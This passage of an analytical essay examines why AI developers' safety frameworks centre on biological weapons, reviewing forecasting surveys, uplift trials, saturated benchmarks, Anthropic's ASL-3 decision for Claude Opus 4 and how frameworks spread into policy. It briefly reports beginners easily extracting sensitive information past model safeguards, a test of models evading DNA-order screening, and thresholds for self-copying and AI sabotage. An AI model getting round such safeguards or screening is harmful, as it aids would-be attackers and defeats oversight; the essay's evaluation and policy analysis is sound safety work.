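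Strong feelings also change how people treat probabilities. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which participants said what they would pay to avoid an imaginary study. The median offer was $1 when the study carried a 1 per cent chance of a $20 penalty and $18 when the chance was 99 per cent, but for the same chances of a painful electric shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

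Sunstein then ran an experiment closer to real policy. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and half the students read a gruesome description of the disease. Among students who read a plain description, the average offer was about $71 for the smaller risk and $194 for the larger one, an increase of 173 per cent. Among those who read the gruesome description, it rose from about $133 to $241, an increase of 81 per cent. Sunstein had expected a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment adds little to the one with the shocks.

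The essay also reports that people were willing to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against every cause of a crash, terrorism included, apparently because the word "terrorism" made them picture a disaster. Officials who saw the box of test tubes that Casagrande took to the White House similarly had a vivid image of the worst case but no estimate of its likelihood.

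Fear probably doesn't explain all of the convergence, however. Most of the experiments involved members of the public or students making hypothetical payments. Experts wrote the frameworks, and Sunstein thinks experts attend to probability much more than other people do. He also accepts that focusing on the worst case can be sensible when nobody can assign a probability, and the frameworks' writers were in a similar position.

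### Severity, materials and the size of the tail

Anthropic's post of September 2025 gives two reasons for prioritising pathogens. A successful attack would be "unusually severe", and materials, whose scarcity used to act as a "passive" defence, have become easier to get. As the other steps get easier, a lack of know-how is more often what stops an attacker, so chatbots matter more. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA filled an order that careful screening should have caught.

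Both reasons are good, but the company published them two years after its first framework, so they may not be the reasons it had in 2023. Neither includes an estimate of how likely the scenario is. Anthropic classes the scenario as a "low-probability/high-impact" risk and says in a footnote that its staff debate how large the risk is.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting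 laboratory problems.

The difference of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people, the smallest toll that counts, and 120,000 if it kills ten million. The forecasters' probabilities are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold gap comes entirely from the assumed size of the epidemic.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) allows for that uncertainty in its model of attacks by individuals or very small groups that kill 100,000 to ten million people. If AI could guide many more science graduates through the laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8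 million each.

That price allows a crude comparison with hacking. At 1,200 deaths a year, the extra biological risk in the survey would cost about $10 billion a year, the same as one NotPetya cyberattack. Karnofsky thinks a flood of new software flaws could plausibly push yearly damage from cyberattacks into the tens of billions, so hacking could easily cost more. At 120,000 deaths a year, the biological risk would cost about $1 trillion, far more than hacking. Which threat ranks higher depends on the small chance of an epidemic that kills millions.

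The tail is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers of an earlier forecasting tournament with 169 participants collected forecasts of catastrophic pathogens without written reasons, because they feared the reasons would contain dangerous ideas. That was probably prudent, but it meant readers couldn't see the arguments behind the forecasts.

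There are also reasons to doubt the jump to 1.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, years before most participants expected, so by the experts' own reasoning the risk should already have risen. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that asked 77 people about a slightly broader event, and their median was still 0.3 per cent. After a laboratory trial found that chatbots gave beginners no significant help, the median among those who answered again fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The second panel had a larger share of professional-standard forecasters, which may explain some of the gap between the surveys. The middle half of its members' first answers spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Both surveys counted laboratory accidents along with attacks.

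The three estimates also don't independently confirm one another, because some of the same people worked on them. Righetti and Bridget Williams worked together on the first survey, and Williams later helped run a survey for Righetti's report and was an author of the later study. Emily Soice, who led the write-up of the MIT classroom exercise, was also an author of the first survey. The forecasters were more varied than the researchers, and they are the better reason to take the numbers seriously.

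### Whether the threat suits the companies

A less flattering explanation is that developers prefer this danger because it benefits them. A warning that a chatbot could replace a virologist also advertises the chatbot. The blame falls on a criminal, and the remedy bothers few customers. Some remedies would also hurt competitors. For example, the experts in the first survey thought that requiring developers to keep the most capable models' weights private would reduce the risk. That requirement would suit Anthropic and OpenAI better than companies that let anyone download their best models.

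Anthropic's spending on classifiers and Amodei's view that the time for a law on biological risks may be near do not settle whether the company's motives are sincere. A company that already pays for a safeguard gains if the law makes its rivals pay too, so it might lobby for the same bill whether or not it is sincere. The doubters have interests too. Peppin and colleagues, who judged the research on AI and biology "nascent" and often speculative, included employees of Cohere, an AI company.

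Better evidence would come from cases where guarding against the danger conflicts with a company's interests. If a developer kept its classifiers even though they had begun to drive away pharmaceutical customers, or even though its rivals had dropped theirs, the cynical account would look weaker. Internal records of the threats a company considered and rejected would be even more informative.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts, who as a group have less commercial interest in the answer than AI developers, to rate 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. The five they expected to do the most severe harm by 2030 were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competitive races between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The panel rated weapons and hacking as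 one item, so the results don't show where pathogens alone would have ranked. Some members may also have worked for companies with a stake in the answer. Still, the results give little support to the idea that developers invented a danger for their own convenience. The high rankings of concentration of power and false information are more awkward for developers, whose frameworks mostly leave out both.

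Amodei's essay contains the same mismatch. He calls biology "by far" the most worrying way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction, but then says the use of AI to seize power should probably worry people substantially more. Self-interest might explain why the frameworks do not name that threat, because the suspects would include governments that buy AI and perhaps the companies that make it. Another possible reason is that there is no agreed way to test how useful a chatbot would be in a coup.

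## Why tests of AI help with biology have not closed the question

Developers have many tests of whether a chatbot would help with biology, though no agreed test of whether it would help with a coup. Since 2023 they have used multiple-choice questions, written plans, simulated laboratories and eight weeks of real laboratory work. None of these tests has established whether a chatbot would enable a beginner to make a dangerous pathogen. Secrecy and expense explain part of the failure, but much of it comes from the reasoning the tests rely on.

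As Karnofsky noted, written questions are useful mainly when a model does badly. A model that passes could still be harmless, because a beginner might misread its advice, ruin the samples or never obtain the materials. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models uses the term "rule-out" for evaluations that can show a model has not crossed a threshold, and most of the company's tests are of this type. A "rule-in" evaluation, which would show that a model had crossed the threshold, is much harder to run because it usually needs human volunteers.

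Testing therefore tends to go in a loop. At first a developer's model fails the test, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. When a later model passes, the developer can no longer rule out danger but cannot demonstrate it either, so it adds safeguards as a precaution and commissions a harder test. That test takes months, and the company is selling a newer model by the time the results arrive. Another test is then the natural recommendation whatever the results, because the new model might give more help than an old one that gave little, and sceptics can respond to a finding that the old model gave a lot of help by naming a step that the test left out.

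### Benchmarks

In June 2025 two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reviewed eight companies' published biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). They found that benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. How much outsiders knew about a model's biological abilities therefore depended heavily on which company had made it.

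The benchmarks vary in quality. One widely used set tests hazardous knowledge in a style that Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. In another, the model must find mistakes inserted into published laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg think more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit to which Esvelt belonged. Its questions are about fixing practical problems in a virology laboratory, often with an image attached, and its writers tried to choose questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet.

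Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on VCT questions in their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent. At least in the version that Anthropic uses, an answer counts only if it includes every true statement on the list and no false ones. This strict marking helps explain the specialists' low scores, and it means that a model with twice their score does not have twice their skill.

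Anthropic had set its threshold on this test at the experts' average score. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a few months before Opus 4, had already scored above it, but the company judged that model far enough from dangerous to release with ordinary protections. Opus 4 scored higher still, and Anthropic then treated the test as saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the company to use it to rule out dangerous abilities.

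Ho and Berg found that models scored mostly below human experts on public benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above them on most of these benchmarks by 2025. As more harmless models pass a test, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous and all 10 pass. If only 9 of the 90 harmless models also pass, 10 of the 19 passing models are dangerous, so a pass is alarming. If 81 of the harmless models pass, only 10 of the 91 passing models are dangerous, so a pass hardly changes the estimated risk. In both cases, a model that fails is harmless, but few new models fail.

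Nobody knows how many harmless models would pass the real tests, because nobody has an independent way to tell which models are harmless. Ho and Berg call high scores "highly ambiguous" for this reason, though they give the VCT more weight than the other tests because it is difficult and concerns practical work.

### Trials of written plans

Trials with volunteers come closer to measuring uplift. Two studies published in early 2024 included a group without chatbots, which Esvelt's classroom exercise had lacked. In one of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), RAND recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models. They worked in groups of three. All the groups could use the internet, and randomly chosen groups also had a chatbot. Judges scored each group's plan for an attack. The plans written with a chatbot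 did not score significantly higher, meaning that chance could explain any difference. RAND did not name the models.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study in which 100 people completed written tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The paper reports "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive.

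Readers soon mistook an inconclusive gain for no gain. A forum post that quoted the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. Peppin and colleagues made a similar jump in more careful language, concluding from these studies and a few others that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. The studies could not support so firm a conclusion, since a trial with 15 groups will miss a moderate effect more often than not. Walsh (2024) gave the better reading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that both reports were useful mainly for designing later research.

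Anthropic's planning trial in 2025 found a much larger difference. According to the system card, in groups of 8 to 10, people with only the internet averaged 25 per cent on the graders' scale, those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. That is an uplift of 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and about 2.5 times for Opus 4. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

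Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noticed that five times the internet group's 25 per cent is 125 per cent, which nobody can score if the scale stops at 100. The company's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, is also unreachable if it means a gain of 80 points, because the most anyone could gain from 25 is 75. If both assumptions are right, this trial could have shown that a model's risk was acceptable or left it uncertain, but no result could have met either criterion for significant additional risk.

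The system card also gives wide margins, plus or minus 13 points, for both the internet score and the Opus 4 score. If these margins describe the uncertainty in each average, the Opus 4 score could be as low as 1.3 times the internet score (50 against 38) or as high as 6.3 times (76 against 12). That range includes values on both sides of the company's thresholds.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

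In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to respond to results like these. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model needed these defences if it reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was far enough below one. Uncertainty about a model close to the threshold was therefore a reason to add them.

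The evidence on Opus 4 pointed in several directions:

| Test | Line set in advance | Opus 4 result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Cleared below 50 per cent, of concern above 80 | 83 and 72 per cent |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Beat experts on 27 | Beat experts on 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Succeed fully on one agent | No full success |

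On the 33 questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, although the company thought the human grading was unreliable. In the planning trial, it stayed below the 2.8 threshold, but the company considered the result too close to rule out danger. Specialists who tested the model for three days thought it substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

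Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, with protections that included more than 100 security controls and real-time classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. The company said it had not determined whether the model needed these protections. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards for its next top model. It wanted to have them ready before they became necessary and to get practice in running them.

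Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, although they did not think the tests provided strong evidence that a chatbot could enable an amateur to make a weapon. Those judgements are compatible because a precaution can be reasonable when a danger has been neither proven nor ruled out. This precaution also imposed fairly little burden.

Adding protections as a precaution did not establish whether the model needed them. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if further evaluation cleared the model, and said that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill. In a small study it had already run in 2024, eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. All eight did surprisingly well, including those without Claude.

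The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people believed. The inference is reasonable, even though the result seemed reassuring. When nearly everyone succeeds, a model has no room to help, but lack of skill is evidently not stopping anyone either. Still, the evidence was weak because the trial had only eight people and the tasks were easy. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

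### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that later led forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk slightly. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

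The participants worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but received no procedure, and their only training for the work was in safety. The models had no safety classifiers. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers publicly registered their plan beforehand so that they could not choose a flattering measure of success afterwards.

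That measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

Other measures favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so they might have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

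The trial's chief weakness was that few people finished. The researchers had planned on 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the group with models finishing, and experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. But if a quarter of the people with models had finished, a trial of this size would have detected a difference that large more than nine times in ten.

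One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, was backed by AI companies that might have welcomed reassurance, while the other, a charity concerned with pandemics, might have expected the results to confirm its fears. Each funder had one representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. Righetti, who had estimated the cost of AI-assisted attacks, was one of the two senior authors.

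### Why plans improved more than laboratory work

The largest recent estimate of uplift comes from a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biological problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

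| Trial | Participants | Models | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 45, mixed expertise | Not named | Attack plans | No significant gain |
| OpenAI | 100, half with doctorates | GPT-4 | Written tasks | Mild, inconclusive gain |
| Anthropic, planning | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Acquisition plans | 2.5 and 1.7 times the score |
| Anthropic, pilot | 8 | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory work | No gain seen |
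| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from three companies | Virus-making stand-in | No significant gain |
| Zhang | Novices | Several | Problems on a computer | 4.2 times as accurate |

Better models explain some of the change since 2024, but not the whole pattern. People in both Anthropic's planning trial and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had access to Claude Opus 4. In the first, it multiplied scores for written plans by about 2.5, while in the second, access to it and rival models multiplied success at a typical laboratory task by perhaps 1.4. The two numbers measure different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. Still, the larger gain in planning fits their general finding that AI has so far helped more with digital tasks than with physical ones.

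The simplest explanation is that a model can do nearly all of a written task itself. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than the beginners who were using them. In a laboratory, the person must describe a problem to the model accurately, recognise a bad suggestion and carry out a good one by hand. Benchmark questions leave out this difficulty because experts write them with the right technical terms and the details that matter, which a beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not be able to identify.

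The volunteers' behaviour in the Boston trial fits this account. Those with models sent them an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a picture. The heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing something.

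The models also gave wrong advice. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and join them. Participants could choose the pieces on a computer, so models should have been good at helping. The original study counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill, but counting just the 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21 per cent to as much as 41 per cent.

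This is good evidence that poor advice caused some of the failures that others had attributed to poor manual skill, but weaker evidence about how many people would have succeeded with good advice. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, who might have failed at the bench even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. A repeat of the Boston trial could refute that prediction, but no one has run one yet.

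### Tacit knowledge and the rest of the chain

Sceptics had expected this kind of gap between planning and laboratory work. Years before ChatGPT, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that making a weapon takes skills people learn by working beside others who already have them. On this view, even the hardest question-and-answer test does not measure the main obstacle.

Peppin and colleagues extend the objection to the whole series of steps from intention to release, in which getting information is only an early step. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. When they wrote, they knew of no experiment that linked a chatbot's help with information to success at any later step. They recommended studying the steps as a whole and paying more attention to AI tools built for biology than to general chatbots.

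The Boston trial filled only part of that gap. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, equip it or buy supplies without arousing suspicion. They also did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, and some tasks were easier than their real equivalents. But they had only 156 hours each and could not do homework, whereas a determined attacker could go on for years.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio's fullest answer to the sceptics, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers at least three different things: expert judgement that people could write down but seldom do, physical skill such as a steady hand, and the knowledge of a team whose members have learned to work together. They then rank laboratory skills by the time needed to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one, while diagnosing a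 failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that critics treat all of this as a single high barrier, and that the easiest route to serious harm requires only the basic skills.

As evidence, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering living things, and teenagers who have edited bacteria at home. These examples show that many people can learn to work in a laboratory. But most of those people had teachers, colleagues or a community to ask, which is the help that Ouagrham-Gormley says matters. The claim about the easiest route is also hard for an outsider to assess, because publishing a full defence of it would be dangerous.

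The Boston results partly support both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on personal instruction, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic techniques. Yet about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the three central tasks in eight weeks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and half of them could use the best models then on sale. Ho and Berg add that virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories.

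If basic laboratory skills are easy to learn, a chatbot adds little by teaching people what they could have learned from videos. But its help with information matters more when the laboratory stage is easier, just as it does when materials are cheaper. Arguments against the tacit-knowledge barrier are therefore reasons to give written tests more weight than sceptics do, but they are less informative about whether AI can improve someone's laboratory technique.

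Automation may eventually change this debate. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory called AutoDNA in which AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026) comments in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such systems can reduce the tacit knowledge their users need. But the laboratory still relied on human expertise to build it, stock it and repair equipment that failed. The demonstrations also involved only DNA and similar molecules, and nobody measured how much a beginner could do with the system.

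### Who makes the next test

A developer that wants a harder biological test can usually buy one. SecureBio wrote the VCT and two of the other tests that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4, and helped to write a third. Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the planning trial, supplied the 33 questions on biological weapons and probed the models for dangerous answers. Deloitte had bought Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, in April 2024, so the firm behind most of the early studies was still doing this work as part of Deloitte. Faculty.ai supplied computational tasks, and two other companies recruited the volunteers. The Frontier Model Forum shares the VCT among the main developers, so they don't each have to create their own test.

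Governments use the same specialists. In October 2026, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, introduced a test made with SecureBio. Some developers of specialised biological models withhold details to prevent misuse, and the test checks whether a coding agent can recreate such a model from what they do publish.

New tests also keep appearing as the models improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published in November 2026, contains several evaluations that were new to Turner (2026), who reviewed them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, and its predictions are checked against 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. In another, the model has to come up with new computational methods. A third, from the supplier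 Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete alone. OpenAI calls all three exploratory. They test far more than textbook knowledge, but a high score on any of them would again leave open what a malicious beginner could do.

A positive result, like a doubtful one, can prompt more testing. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, which might lower the expertise users need. They recommended targeted testing of whether agents could use that software for design.

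All of this could happen in good faith. People who specialise in biological tests will think of better ones, and a saturated test needs replacing. But SecureBio has advised Anthropic on the nature of the threat, written tests for it, argued that the main reason for doubt is a myth and helped to reinterpret the largest trial. SecureBio's analysis of the notebooks gives specific counts that other researchers with access to the records could check, which is a better safeguard than a general assurance of independence.

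Better reporting would help too, because developers often publish too little for outsiders to judge a test. Some secrecy protects dangerous details, but Ho and Berg doubt that this explains leaving out something as harmless as the highest possible score in a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess existing reports. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three system cards with the standard, all from that spring, before the standard existed.

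A developer that followed such a standard would have to explain what its scores and thresholds meant, so confusion like that over the 125 per cent threshold should become rarer. However, even a well-reported benchmark does not measure what happens in a laboratory. The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It makes those tests easier to run well and to compare, which gives developers another reason to keep running them.

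### What could end the loop

A strong positive result could close the question. If a third of beginners with a current model completed the Boston tasks, compared with 6 or 7 per cent of those without one, few people would still doubt that AI can help with laboratory work. Sceptics could still point to the difficulty of obtaining materials and releasing a pathogen. But Anthropic's 2025 threshold required only that a model could "significantly assist" people with basic training, and a fivefold increase would surely meet it.

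A convincing negative result is also possible but would take more work. The trial would need enough participants to rule out any uplift that matters, so someone would have to decide beforehand how much uplift matters. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this. Their analysis probably rules out an increase of more than 2.6 times on a typical task with mid-2025 models, but whether that is reassuring depends on the threshold chosen.

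Even a large negative trial would apply only to the models it tested. Ho and Berg suggest repeating in-depth studies at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of with every release. If several trials in a row used the same tasks and found no growth in uplift while models' benchmark scores rose greatly, the sceptics' account would become much more convincing, whereas steady growth would count against it. A single trial cannot show whether uplift is growing, and results from trials with different tasks could not be compared.

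Repeated trials would work best if believers and sceptics designed them together and wrote down in advance which results would change their minds. Developers could also write down in advance which results would change their minds about their safeguards. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it accepted that it might later find them unnecessary, but its announcement did not specify what evidence would justify removing them.

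## How the scenario spread through company policies and laws

Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 under a policy it had written voluntarily in 2023. Other developers, and then legislators, took up the idea. Nearly all the resulting documents name biological or CBRN weapons, although tests had left it largely unclear how much AI helps anyone make them.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, explains this kind of resemblance between organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or textbook publishers. Governments and others that an organisation depends on can pressure it to conform, sometimes just by firmly expecting it to. Managers who cannot tell which methods work copy organisations that seem to be doing well. Members of a profession also tend to approach problems in the same way, because they trained together, read the same guidance and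 change jobs within one field. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations would copy each other most where people are least sure how to achieve their goals. They also warned that organisations can grow more alike without getting better at their work.

AI companies met these conditions in 2023. No one could show which precautions would prevent a catastrophe, the companies hired from the same small circle, and governments were watching. But similarities between the texts don't show which pressure mattered most, and each company may have reached the same sound conclusion independently. The order of events and the differences between the texts are better evidence.

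### A policy written for others to copy

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily committed to the White House that they would test their models before release. They promised to pay significant attention to a list of dangers that began with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, followed by hacking, models controlling physical systems or copying themselves, and social harms such as bias.

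Anthropic published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* two months later. It modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Those rules are partly based on the containment levels proposed at Asilomar. Anthropic holds that risk governance in this field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and in October 2024 it wrote that it had aimed to offer an example other developers might draw on.

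OpenAI released a trial version of its own framework in December 2023. This first version tracked hacking, persuasion, "model autonomy" and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt a framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on a later edition. Google DeepMind (2024) chose autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

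GovAI reports that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This is most convincing for the frameworks' structure, in which a given level of ability triggers a given set of safeguards, because the White House commitments contained nothing like it. The emphasis on biology came earlier, from the commitments themselves, which all three companies had already signed and which listed biological risks first.

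### The Seoul deadline

Governments then began to expect companies to follow this practice. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025. The promise was not legally binding, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks that month.

The companies remained free to decide which severe risks to cover, but a statement by ministers at the same summit described two in particular: models that help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. Of the twelve frameworks on METR's list, eleven include biological or CBRN risk, but only four include loss of control or something close to it. If official pressure had determined the frameworks' contents, most of them should have included both dangers. Governments seem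 to have had more influence over when companies wrote frameworks than over which dangers they included.

A company writing its first policy could draw on descriptions of what the existing frameworks had in common. These came from METR, the British government's AI safety institute and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had urged developers to adopt such policies in September 2023, and three years later it was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Karnofsky, who had sketched possible thresholds in 2024, later led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy. A few people were thus writing, comparing and judging the policies. That is common in a young field, but it leaves few outsiders to ask why the policies list the threats they do.

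### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes, which makes its policy the easiest to follow.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Self-copying loses its threshold; automated AI research gains one |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Second CBRN threshold, for help to state programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
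| 3.0 | February 2026 | Sabotage by AI added; nuclear and radiological weapons removed; pause commitment dropped |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for the trust that helps govern the company |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another definition of automated research |

Biological weapons have stayed on the lists of threats throughout, while other entries have been added and removed. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and keep itself running would not need the ASL-3 protections, at least at the level of skill the company had first considered. Reaching that level would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

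The threat model for biology also influenced decisions about model theft. In May 2025, shortly before it activated those protections, Anthropic decided that its security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a general way around the safeguards than from theft of the model.

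Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a complete rewrite. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new version separated known chemical and biological weapons from new ones and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed references to hacking, which had been under "active assessment" but had never had a formal threshold. GovAI found no explanation for these removals in the policy and suggests that Anthropic may now consider such risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

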